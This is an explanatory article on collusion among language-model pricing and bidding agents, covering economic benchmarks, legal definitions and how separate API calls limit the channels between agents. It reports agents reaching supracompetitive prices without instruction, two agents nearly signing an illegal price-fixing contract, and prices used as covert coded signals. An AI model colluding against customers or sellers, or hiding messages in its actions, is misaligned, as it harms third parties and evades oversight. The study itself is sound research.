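# Collusion among language-model agents in one market, and what separate API calls rule out

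## Language-model agents as bidders and sellers

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make decisions. Firms have used software to set prices and place bids for years, but someone had to build or train that software for each task. A language model needs only instructions in ordinary words, and one commercially sold model can serve a shop, its rival and the wholesaler that supplies both. Economists and competition authorities usually assume that rival firms decide separately. If one model plays every bidder in an auction, it is unclear whether there are several competitors or only one.

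Language-model agents in the same market could collude, either by agreement or by responding to each other in a pattern that needs no agreement. Rivals who coordinate can keep money that competition would have passed to the other side of the market. The risk depends largely on what the agents have in common. Two agents running on the same model share everything it learned in training, but each can act on information that the other never receives.

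### How a model becomes an agent

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that computes with them. Training fixes the weights, so every later request to the same version of the model uses the same weights, whoever sends it. The model takes in text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The model's context is all the text it can read during this process, which consists of the instructions, any market data, any notes and the answer so far. Apart from chance, only the weights and the context can affect the output.

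The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The program divides the model's scores for the candidate tokens by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. For example, if a bidding agent can bid only 8 or 9, and the score for 9 is one point higher, it bids 9 about 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and 62 percent at 2. Near zero, it almost always bids 9, and so does any other agent with the same model and context. Some hosted models don't let the caller change the temperature.

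Most firms use a model by sending requests over the internet to the company that hosts it. Each request is called an API (application programming interface) call. The model keeps no memory of a plain call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the programmers' guide to the Claude models, describes the default call as "stateless", which means the caller sends the whole conversation again with each request. A programmer can also make up the model's earlier answers in that conversation, and the model continues from them as it would from its own.

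OpenAI likewise treats each text-generation request as independent, but offers optional storage. A caller can open a conversation object that keeps messages and tool results across sessions, or can attach a new request to an earlier response. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input when a caller chains responses this way, which suggests that the service sends the old text to the model again. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, which deletes a stored thread within an hour of its last use. In all of these cases, the memory is text in a database, and the model's weights don't change.

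An agent that has to compete for hundreds of rounds therefore needs somebody to supply its past. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a design that makes the parts easy to see. In each of 300 rounds their program made one call for each firm. The text of the call contained:

- the goal, which was to maximise the firm's profit in the long run;
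- the firm's unit cost, and wording to discourage absurdly high prices;
- up to 100 rounds of market history, with every firm's prices but only the firm's own sales and profit;
- the "plans and insights" that the agent had written in the round before.

The model then explained its reasoning, wrote new plans and insights, and chose a price. The program calculated how much each firm sold, saved the notes and began the next round. The notes went into the same agent's next call and no other agent's, and the separate calls kept them private. The instructions described them to the model as files "written by a previous copy of yourself", which is accurate enough. Over the 300 rounds, each agent is a series of calls linked by a page of text. Fish and colleagues note that commercial agents now usually come with a memory module that does the same job.

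### Three markets and their benchmarks

In a first-price auction each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Take two bidders who each value an item at 10, with a coin toss to settle ties. If both bid 10, the winner pays exactly what the item is worth and nobody earns anything. Yet neither bidder can do better alone, because a lower bid loses the auction and a higher one buys at a loss. Economists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium, and the bid or price in the equilibrium of a single round is the competitive benchmark. (If bids must be in whole cents, a pair of bids at 9.99 or 9.98 also qualifies. The difference is too small to matter.)

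If both bid 2, each wins half the time and gains 8 when it wins, so each has an expected profit of 4, and the seller receives 2 instead of 10. But if one bidder offers 2.01 while the other stays at 2, it wins for certain and earns 7.99, which is 3.99 more than before, and the other earns nothing. Each bidder therefore has an incentive to outbid the other, so the low bids are unstable in a single auction.

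The opposite benchmark is the monopoly benchmark, the price that a group of sellers would choose to maximise their joint profit. For bidders, who buy, its counterpart is the lowest bid that the auction accepts. If that is zero, two bids of zero give each bidder an expected profit of 5. Researchers often place an observed market between the two benchmarks with a collusion index:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

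An index of 0 means competitive profit and an index of 1 means monopoly profit.

| Bids | Profit of bidder A | Profit of bidder B | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 2, B 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| A 2.01, B 2 | 7.99 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A 0, B 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The index measures how much money the bidders keep as a group in the averaged rounds, not whether they are coordinating. It hardly changes when A outbids B, even though A has just abandoned whatever restraint there was.

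A low bid is also weak evidence of collusion unless we know what the bidders knew. In many auctions, each bidder knows only its own value. If two bidders draw their values evenly from 0 to 10, in equilibrium each bids half its value, so a bidder with a value of 8 would bid 4 without colluding.

In repeated price competition, the agents are the sellers. In each round, the firms post prices at the same time, customers respond, and every firm sees all the prices before the next round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out a two-seller version that can be solved by hand. Each firm sells a − b × (own price) + d × (rival's price) units, and with a unit cost of c the competitive price is (a + bc) / (2b − d). With a = 10, b = 2, d = 1 and c = 1, the competitive price is 4, and each firm sells 6 units and earns 18. Even full competition leaves the sellers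 a profit, because the two products differ and some customers stay with the more expensive one. A price of 4 is therefore not supracompetitive, although it is far above the cost of 1.

Joint profit in this market peaks when both firms charge 5.50 and earn 20.25 each. As in the auction, a firm can gain by deviating. If it alone cuts its price to 4.40, it earns 22.78 in that round and its rival earns 15.30. Unlike in a single auction, the rival can respond in the next round. The same is true when the same bidders repeat an auction. The bidder who gained an extra 3.99 by bidding 2.01 loses 4 in every later auction if the other bidder goes back to bidding 10.

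The index can also mislead a reader who takes it for a measure of price, so reports need to give both prices and profits. If both firms charge 4.75, halfway between the benchmarks, the index is already 0.75. If both charge 7, each earns 18 again and the index returns to zero, although customers pay 75 percent more than the competitive price.

Fish and colleagues used a different demand formula, in which customers can also buy from neither firm. With their main settings and a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. They multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 in a third of the sessions and by 10 in another third, because the size of the numbers may affect a language model's behavior, though it would not affect a textbook firm's.

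In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Stock exchanges work this way continuously. With many traders, the equilibrium is close to the price at which supply equals demand, which commonly serves as the competitive benchmark. Suppose three buyers value one unit at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 7. Two units trade at any price between 6 and 7. If all the sellers asked 7.90, the buyers who value the unit at 10 and 8 would still pay, but one seller would have no customer and so a reason to ask for less. Buyers could likewise collude on low bids, so a double auction can have a ring of buyers and a ring of sellers at the same time.

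Agents on both sides of a market can also arrive at a price through conversation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses' agents, exchange messages with them and receive order proposals.

### Agents in real markets

Language models already advise on or set real prices. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Alibaba runs on Xianyu, China's largest marketplace for second-hand goods between individuals. A seller uploads photographs and a description. The system searches the previous 90 days of listings for similar goods, and a fairly small language model compares them with the new item and suggests a price. The seller can accept the price with one click or change it, so this is not full delegation. Millions of sellers use the system daily. It raised the share of suggestions within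 20 percent of the seller's own listing price, the developers' measure of accuracy, from 40 to 72 percent. Two people selling the same phone in the same week get advice from the same model weights, and probably from overlapping lists of comparable phones.

Delegation went further in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), where a Claude agent ran small shops in the company's San Francisco, New York and London offices and set its own prices. Anthropic later gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent running on the same model. The two agents were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, when an employee stepped in. Anthropic said the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots and attributed this to their common model. The two agents worked for one business, so they were not competing, but the episode is a small warning against assuming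 that each additional agent provides an independent judgement.

The nearest real case to one model playing every bidder is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings in a chat channel, with no human approval of individual deals. In the run whose deals were honored, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions drawn from an interview with its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then handed over the goods. Anthropic also ran versions in which a random half of the participants got a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the runs, the larger model obtained $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so the choice of model mattered more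 in this market than that instruction did. However, the participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, the contest organiser, Nof1, gave six different models the same set of prompts and $10,000 each, and let them trade cryptocurrency for just over a fortnight. Four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63 percent of its stake. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more readily than the rest, while Claude Sonnet rarely did so. Because there was only one contest, with one account per model, it is impossible to tell how much of the result was skill and how much was luck.

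Larger firms are moving in the same direction. Keppo and colleagues cite an announcement by Delta Air Lines that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares, although that may not mean a language model. They also judge that language-model pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so most of the evidence on how rival agents treat one another comes from simulated markets.

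## What counts as collusion

The same record of prices or bids in a simulated market can have several causes. Take the two bidders who each value an item at 10. Suppose agents now bid on their behalf in a repeated auction, and both bid 2 in twenty consecutive rounds. The competitive bid is 10, so the seller is losing a lot of money, but the bids alone don't show why.

If agent A sent agent B a message proposing that both bid 2, and B accepted, this is explicit collusion. Explicit collusion is coordination against the other side of the market (here the seller) by communicated agreement.

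Tacit collusion requires no messages. A bids 2 because it expects B to respond to a higher bid by bidding higher too, and B bids 2 for the same reason. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) quotes a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body, in which each firm independently chooses its most profitable strategy and the firms avoid competing by recognising that their profits depend on one another's choices.

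Independent choices can also coincide. Suppose two agents each bid 2 because the same public price guide lists similar items at 2. Their bids will move together whenever the guide changes, but neither bid depends on how the other agent would respond. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) gives a mathematical example with two sellers. Each estimates demand with ordinary statistics and picks the price that maximises its profit in the current round only, so threats about future rounds don't affect its choice. Both prices still rise to the collusive level from time to time, then fall again during a spell of price-cutting.

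Finally, the agents may have failed to find the competitive price. Suppose they learn by trial and error, and early on A bid 3 in a round when B bid 9. A lost and recorded 3 as a bad bid. If A never tries 3 again and B has had similar luck, both stay at 2 even though either would earn more by bidding slightly higher. Sellers can miss the competitive price too. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets in which four agents used the same small GPT model. Their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, and the firms captured none of the extra profit a monopoly would have made.

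An experimenter can learn more by forcing A to bid 2.01 once and watching what happens next.

| Cause of the bids of 2 | B's bids after A's forced bid of 2.01 | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion | Rise, if the agreement includes a penalty | The messages |
| Tacit collusion | Rise, and may later return to 2 | A goes back to 2 to end the penalty |
| Coinciding choices | Stay at 2 | Both bids change when the guide changes |
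| Failure to find the competitive price | Stay at 2 until B learns that 2 now loses | With more experimenting, both bids rise |

Real cases can have more than one of these causes. For example, an agent that follows the price guide without question has also failed to notice that 2.01 would win every auction.

### Reward and punishment

When rivals meet repeatedly, they can reward restraint by keeping prices high and punish undercutting by lowering prices for a time. Whether the punishment deters anyone depends on how much the firms care about later rounds.

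Economists measure this patience with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit earned next round. A firm with a δ of 0 cares only about the current round. Let C be a firm's profit per round while every firm charges the high price, D its profit in the round when it alone undercuts, and N its profit per round at the competitive price. Suppose every firm follows a strategy called grim trigger, charging the high price until any firm undercuts and the competitive price forever after.

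A firm that keeps to the high price earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A firm that undercuts earns D once and N in every later round:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and rearranging gives the patience condition:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The threat is credible because the competitive price is a Nash equilibrium, so no firm would gain by abandoning the punishment.

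Lee's market has four sellers with a unit cost of 1. Each earns 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05 and 0.08 at the competitive price of 1.33. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34. The condition is then δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, so a firm must value the next round's profit at 54 percent or more of the same profit today. If it ignores interest but thinks the market may close, it must put the chance of another round at 54 percent or more.

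Most real firms would easily meet this condition. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that a firm that can change its price daily, at an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent, has a discount factor of about 0.9999. But meeting the condition shows only that firms could sustain the high price. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the firms are, and the condition does not predict which of the two they will reach.

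The threshold also depends on the details of the market. In Lee's example, a cut to about 1.6 is slightly more profitable than a cut to 1.50. It earns roughly 0.355, which raises the threshold to 0.56. The same calculation for the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used gives about 0.39, so the extra rivals in Lee's market make collusion harder to sustain. For the two bidders who both bid 2, the threshold is almost exactly one half.

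A shorter punishment deters undercutting only if the firms are more patient. In Lee's market, undercutting to 1.50 gains 0.14 at once, and each round of punishment costs 0.12. One round is therefore too short to deter undercutting, but two are enough if δ is at least 0.69. With a short punishment, the firms can recover from an accidental price change, whereas under grim trigger a single one ends the high prices for good.

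The firms must also be unsure when the market will end. If they know which round is the last, nothing can deter undercutting in that round. They then have no future reward to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lee avoided this by telling the agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. A language model has no fixed discount factor, so an experimenter has to supply one through the instructions. Keppo and colleagues did this by asking agents to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

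### The broad and the narrow definition

In 2024 Ibrahim Abada, Joseph Harrington, Xavier Lambin and Janusz Meylahn wrote that it was too early to define algorithmic collusion precisely, and offered a broad definition for the time being. On this definition, which Fish and colleagues quote and adopt, algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. How the algorithms keep prices high makes no difference. Two agents stuck at a bid of 2 because neither has experimented enough would count, and so would two agents that punish each other for higher bids. (A language model with fixed weights is a learning algorithm only in a loose sense.)

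The main argument for the broad definition is that customers pay the same high price whatever the reason for it. Keppo and colleagues add that nobody can inspect the reasoning of human executives either. Enforcers look at executives' conduct, whether they coordinate through careful strategy or habit.

Others require a punishment strategy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues write in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that economists generally speak of collusion only when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices. They call this genuine collusion, and they call it spurious when an algorithm charges a high price because it is missing a chance to earn more. They take the requirement from a 2018 article by Harrington, who later helped write the broad definition.

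The narrow definition is useful in practice because the right remedy depends on why prices are high. More experimenting should lead agents to a profitable price they have overlooked, but it could also help patient agents discover how to punish. However, a test for punishment would miss some harmful pricing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that simple learning algorithms have a positive probability of locking into supracompetitive prices permanently, without communication, shared data or any instruction to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the common assumption that only a poor algorithm would reach high prices without threats.

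*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "collusion" in the broad sense but cites work by Hartline, who would instead call some of these high prices unilateral non-competitive behavior. That label may be the clearest for an agent that would charge the same price against any rival.

### Is it only a failure to explore?

Most of this dispute concerns an older kind of pricing program that uses a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the prices in the last round. It usually charges the price with the best estimate but sometimes tries another, and it updates the estimate for the price it charged based on the resulting profit. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that such programs consistently reached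 prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that such results always show sophisticated coordination. They simulated a market in which learning programs ran batteries, buying electricity to store and sell later. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin traced this to imperfect exploration, meaning that the programs had tried too few alternatives to discover what they would have earned by competing. A regulator could therefore improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were still learning.

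Den Boer and colleagues studied the 2020 result more directly. They cut the number of possible prices to two, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so they could check every pair of strategies. Of 1,000 simulations, 41 percent ended with both programs using a strategy that punishes an undercut and can later restore the high price, and 2.4 percent ended in grim trigger. Another 3.6 percent always charged the competitive price. The remaining 53 percent or so ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, though some of these also produced high prices. Den Boer and colleagues also constructed non-collusive strategies that make prices drop and recover after a forced cut, so that pattern does not by itself establish collusion, and the test with a forced bid of 2.01 has the same weakness.

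When den Boer and colleagues let the programs in these simulations explore for much longer, the share that ended in punishment strategies rose to 55 percent, and it fell to 1 percent when they cut exploration short. Too little exploration can therefore explain some high prices, but it can also stop programs from learning real collusion.

Calvano and colleagues make a similar point in a 2023 paper replying to other critics. They compare programs that start with very high estimates for every price, and try each price until its estimate falls, with programs that try prices at random. The unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish rivals, yet those with high starting estimates still settled on prices well above cost. With random exploration, they almost always fell to 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that explored at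 random, remembered the last round and were patient enough earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and they punished forced price cuts.

This is a good answer to the claim that poor exploration explains everything, but it doesn't address two other objections from den Boer and colleagues. The first is that the programs in the 2020 study needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle, while at that study's discount factor only about the first 165 rounds mattered to a firm's total profit. The second is that a rival could do better with a different program. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a well-known alternative called Exp3 scored 0.62 on a version of the collusion index against Q-learning, which scored only 0.26. Two Q-learning programs scored 0.49 against each other, so each firm would have a reason to switch. The version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published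 in 2026 keeps this position and concludes that it "remains to be seen" whether autonomous collusion is a potential threat.

The objection about speed applies much less to language models. Fish and colleagues point out that a language model is already trained and can work in many settings, and their agents reached high prices within 300 rounds. The objection about exploration still matters, since an agent that never tests a lower price has no data on what that price would earn. High prices alone therefore don't establish collusion in the narrow sense, although Fish and colleagues also found pricing patterns consistent with punishment.

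### What the law requires

Competition law usually prohibits explicit collusion but not tacit collusion, even when tacit collusion raises prices just as much. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *OECD workshop addresses algorithms collusion issues* (2017), proving an illegal agreement traditionally requires some evidence of direct or indirect contact, which shows that the firms did not act independently. The usual justification for allowing tacit collusion is that a shop can hardly avoid noticing the prices across the street, and a court could not sensibly order it to ignore them. In many markets, responding quickly to a rival's price also keeps prices low.

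Pricing algorithms make this rule hard to apply because they can track every rival's prices and respond at once without any contact between the firms. The European Union's main prohibition is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that Article 101 leaves a gap when self-learning systems coordinate prices without human input or explicit agreement. Fisher (2025) found no consensus on whether existing antitrust laws can cover autonomous collusion. If two language-model agents agreed on a price by message, there would at least be a record of contact, but it is less clear who would be responsible if neither owner had intended the agreement.

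A shared supplier of pricing software can provide the missing contact between competitors. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software enabled landlords to share sensitive rent data and align their prices (Jain and Kiran, 2025, *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*). On that theory, the landlords never had to speak to one another because the supplier's system combined their data. Keppo and colleagues also describe it as a case about information-sharing.

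A violation is harder to show if the rivals merely buy the same product. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) cites a 2024 brief in which the Federal Trade Commission argued that existing rules already cover rivals who use the same pretrained algorithm or agree on its settings. Courts may disagree, though. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

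Harrington has proposed a way to look for signs of an agreement in firms' prices. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* explains that if firms have agreed to adopt a supplier's algorithm, the algorithm's prices should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than other firms. Harrington intends this as one piece of evidence among others.

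Rivals that use the same hosted language model share a supplier, as the landlords in the RealPage allegations did, but a plain API call does not pass one firm's data to another. The resemblance is therefore weak unless the host or a company that builds pricing software on the model pools its customers' information.

US enforcers have nevertheless spoken more sternly about AI pricing. In 2025 a senior Justice Department official warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement", as Keppo and colleagues report. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, who said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Glad said. He was warning firms that they will have to answer for what their agents do,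 but enforcers must still prove an agreement.

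## Why each agent gets its own API call

An experiment can only show collusion if at least two agents are making decisions. The easiest way to simulate an auction is to describe all the bidders to a language model in one request and ask for all the bids, but then there is only one decision-maker. Most experiments on collusion therefore give each agent its own API call.

### One round, run two ways

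Suppose bidders A and B in a first-price auction each draw a value uniformly from 0 to 10. A draws 8 and B draws 6. In equilibrium each bids half its value, so A bids 4, B bids 3, and A wins and earns 4.

In the single-call design, the experimenter gives the model the rules and both bidders' values in one prompt and asks it to play both bidders. The model writes A's bid first, then writes B's bid with A's bid and both values in its context, so the bids are not actually sealed. If the model maximizes joint profit, it can have A bid 0.01 and B bid 0, which leaves A with 7.99 and the seller with 0.01. It can also write the competitive bids of 4 and 3. Either way, one calculation produced both bids, so it makes little sense to ask whether A and B colluded.

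In the separate-call design, a program runs the auction:

1. It draws the values and writes a text for each bidder, with the rules, that bidder's own value and that bidder's private notes.
2. It sends the texts to the model in separate calls.
3. It waits until it has every answer and reads the bid from each.
4. It works out the winner and the payment, and only then adds the result to the texts for the next round.

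Waiting to reveal the bids until every agent has answered matters as much as making separate calls. If the program showed A's bid of 4 to B before B answered, B could bid 4.01, win, and earn 1.99.

Private values also make collusion itself harder. Suppose A and B are both willing to bid 0. Neither can tell which of them values the item more, so a coin toss decides who gets it, and their joint profit averages 7. In a single call, the model can see that A values the item more, so it can have A win and secure a joint profit of nearly 8.

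*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used separate calls to compare simulated bidders with human ones. The program wrote a separate prompt for each of three bidders, containing the rules and that bidder's value, and sent the three prompts to the model in parallel. It then extracted the bids from the answers and calculated the winner, payment and profits. All three bidders in an auction ran on the same model.

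### What changes when one call plays everyone

No experiment appears to have run the same auction or pricing market both with one call for all the agents and with a separate call for each, so nobody knows how much a single call would change the bids or prices. The closest comparisons come from bargaining games and simulated conversations.

*Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver a share of a dollar and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. In the single-call version, GPT-4 wrote strategies for both players and then played five rounds for both. In the other version, each player was a separate agent that could not see whether the other had been told to be greedy or fair. The separate agents behaved consistently with human players in 35 of 40 games, compared with 20 of 40 for the single call.

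Two of the published games suggest a reason. In the game run in a single call, the proposer's strategy was to offer 50 cents and the receiver's was to refuse anything less. The strategies matched, and nothing changed for five rounds. In the game with separate calls, the proposer had to find out what the receiver would accept. It offered 50 cents three times and then tried 40, which happened to be the receiver's hidden limit. But the separate agents also had memory and planning steps that the single call lacked, so the shared context may not explain the whole gap.

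Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, came closer to separating the causes. They simulated conversations between characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over second-hand goods. These negotiations ended in a sale 94 percent of the time when a single call generated the whole conversation, but only 30 percent of the time when each character had its own agent.

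In a third version, each character had its own agent, but the agents could read each other's goals and secrets. This version matched the single call when the characters had to find a mutual friend, but when they haggled, the separate agents achieved their goals significantly less well. Writing all the characters in one call therefore seems to matter in addition to sharing the information, at least when the characters' interests conflict.

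These results come from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both very old models. They also concern a sale, whereas collusion works against someone outside the agreement. A model playing rival bidders in a single call might write a bidding war as readily as it writes collusion.

Zhou and colleagues also found that papers often don't report which design they used. For one well-known simulation of a small town, Zhou and colleagues had to read the code to find out. Its initial version used a single call to write all sides of the conversations.

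Separate calls are not more realistic in every respect. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compared survey respondents simulated together in one request with respondents simulated in separate requests. The shared request made the correlations between survey variables less accurate but brought the answers to individual questions closer to those of real people.

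A single call costs less, because the experimenter sends the rules only once, but it requires telling the model to ignore the other bidders' values. Work in other fields suggests that such an instruction is unreliable. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that when a model judges several items in one prompt, its verdict on each depends on the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a model serving several people in one context cannot reliably track whose information is whose. It cites leaks in roughly 40 percent of cases when models summarised meetings between several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions.

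*CaFe* (2026), a study of simulated road traffic, compared instructions with an enforced boundary. When the model could read other vehicles' private plans, 26.7 percent of nearby vehicles reacted to them, even though each vehicle had its own instructions. When the simulator withheld the plans, none did.

### The argument for isolation

The case for separate calls rests on how a model produces an answer. For the two bidders, it goes like this:

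1. The answer to a call depends only on the text of the call, the model's weights and the random choice of tokens.
2. A's text contains nothing about B's private value, notes or current bid, and B's text contains nothing about A's.
3. The weights stay the same throughout the auction, and each call makes its own random choices.
4. Therefore B's private value and current bid cannot influence A's bid, and A's cannot influence B's.

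We can write this more exactly. Let x_A and x_B be the two texts, w the weights, and b_A and b_B the bids. Then

P(b_A, b_B | x_A, x_B, w) = P(b_A | x_A, w) × P(b_B | x_B, w)

Once we know the texts and the weights, we learn nothing more about A's bid by seeing B's. If the experimenter changes B's value from 6 to 9 and leaves A's text alone, A should make each possible bid with the same probability as before.

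Agents also have to pass information to each other to make an agreement. If A proposes that both bid 2, some trace of the proposal has to appear in B's input before B can accept it, and some trace of the acceptance has to appear in A's. Separate API calls rule out direct communication, so this information can travel only through the experiment or its surroundings. The same is true of secret messages, because even a hidden code has to be in text that the other agent receives.

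Separate calls don't guarantee the second premise, which is about what the texts contain. *JevBench* (2026) tested 21 models that answer batches of questions. Nineteen processed each question independently of the rest of the batch. One of the other two handled each question in its own prompt, but that prompt also listed all the other questions, and changing their order altered the answers in 96 percent of the tests. An auction program would have the same flaw if it pasted every bidder's value into every bidder's prompt.

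The third premise can also fail. Some models let the caller set the seed, the number that starts the random choices. If a program gives every call the same seed, those choices become correlated across calls. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* did this deliberately as a check. Two bidders with the same seed might make the same lucky or unlucky choices, although neither would learn anything about the other.

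Agents can still collude even if all the premises hold. The formula takes the two texts as given, and in a repeated auction the texts share a lot of content, including past bids. Suppose both bidders value every item at 10 and each agent plays grim trigger, bidding 2 until either bid changes and 10 in every round after that. In round 7, both texts show that the last bids were 2 and 2, so both calls return 2. If A bids 2.01 instead, that bid appears in B's text for round 8, and B bids 10.

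Agents can collude tacitly even when every API call is isolated. They don't need to communicate, since each could arrive at a collusive strategy by reasoning about past results or because they run on the same model. Fish and colleagues kept their pricing agents in separate calls with no messages between them, and the agents still set prices well above the competitive level.

"Independent" is therefore ambiguous in descriptions of these experiments. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of methods for reducing false answers, specifies that "independent" refers only to the boundary between API calls, and that all 100 runs of each method in the relevant test used the same prompt. Two bidding agents can be independent in this sense and still make the same bid every time.

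### Which channels remain

A channel is any path by which one agent's information or choice can reach another. The table also includes shared weights and instructions because they can make the agents act alike, even though they carry no information between agents during an auction.

| Channel | What it could carry | Do separate calls close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common context | Private values, reasoning and current bids | Yes, if the program writes a separate text for each agent |
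| Messages | Proposals, promises and threats | Yes, unless the program delivers them |
| Shared notes | Plans and records of agreements | Only if each agent's notes go into its own calls and no others |
| Public history | Past bids or prices and the responses to them | No |
| Tools | Anything that one agent can write and another can read, such as a file or web page | No |
| Later training on logged queries | Traces of an agent's plans, in the weights of a later model | No, but the host can exclude the queries from training |
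| Common weights | The same habits and default choices | No |
| Common instructions | The same goals, hints and example numbers | No |

Fish and colleagues closed the first three channels with separate calls and private notes. They could have removed the notes, but agents need them to do the job well. In a test with only one firm, the agent found the profit-maximising price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the program erased them after every round.

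Fish and colleagues also made sure that the models' developers did not train on the agents' queries. Otherwise, one agent's plans could in principle have entered the weights of a later model and influenced another agent's prices. They leave open whether this worry is justified. Within a single run the risk was small, because their main experiment used one date-stamped version of GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues show that separate agents can acquire at least the habits of a single call through training. They trained GPT-3.5 on conversations that a single call had written, then gave each character its own agent again. The share of negotiations that ended in a sale rose from 30 to 93 percent, almost matching the single call. The agents communicated only through their conversation, but both had learned from texts in which a single call wrote both sides.

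Agents can also get the same instructions outside an experiment. Fish and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share ready-made instructions, including some for pricing assistants. Competing sellers who pick the same assistant would give their agents the same instructions without speaking to each other.

The agents in their experiment could still communicate through the public history, because each saw its rival's past prices. A price could serve as a coded message. In one prompt printed in the paper, the unit cost is $1, the highest price any customer would pay is $4.51, and the history rounds prices to the cent. This leaves about 350 possible prices, enough to encode roughly one letter of text per round. But both agents would have to know the code already, and using it would often mean charging unprofitable prices.

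Whether agents share an API call and whether firms see their rivals' prices are separate choices for the experimenter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) treats price visibility as its own setting and reports it for each experiment. The experimenter also needs to check what the feedback reveals. In the auction version of Fish and colleagues' experiment, the program told a losing bidder the winning bid and told a winner the lowest bid that would still have won. With only two bidders, either piece of feedback reveals the rival's bid.

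In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), four merchants make simultaneous sealed offers to each customer. Afterwards, they all see who won, with what product and at what price, but not the losing offers. Hiding those offers would make it harder for colluding agents to check who had kept to a low or high price. However, only one of the four merchants was a language model, so the experiment can't show whether several would coordinate.

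In Shah and colleagues' main experiments, bidders got new values in every auction and saw no results from earlier ones. In the sealed-bid auctions, each bidder also acted only once, so there was no public history. In first-price auctions with private values, about 86 percent of GPT-4o's bids that missed the equilibrium were too high, so these isolated bidders showed no general tendency to bid low.

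In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and a bidder's best strategy is to bid their true value whatever the others do. In these auctions, 81 percent of GPT-4o's mistaken bids were too low. Such bids reduce the seller's revenue, but the bidders could not reward or punish one another.

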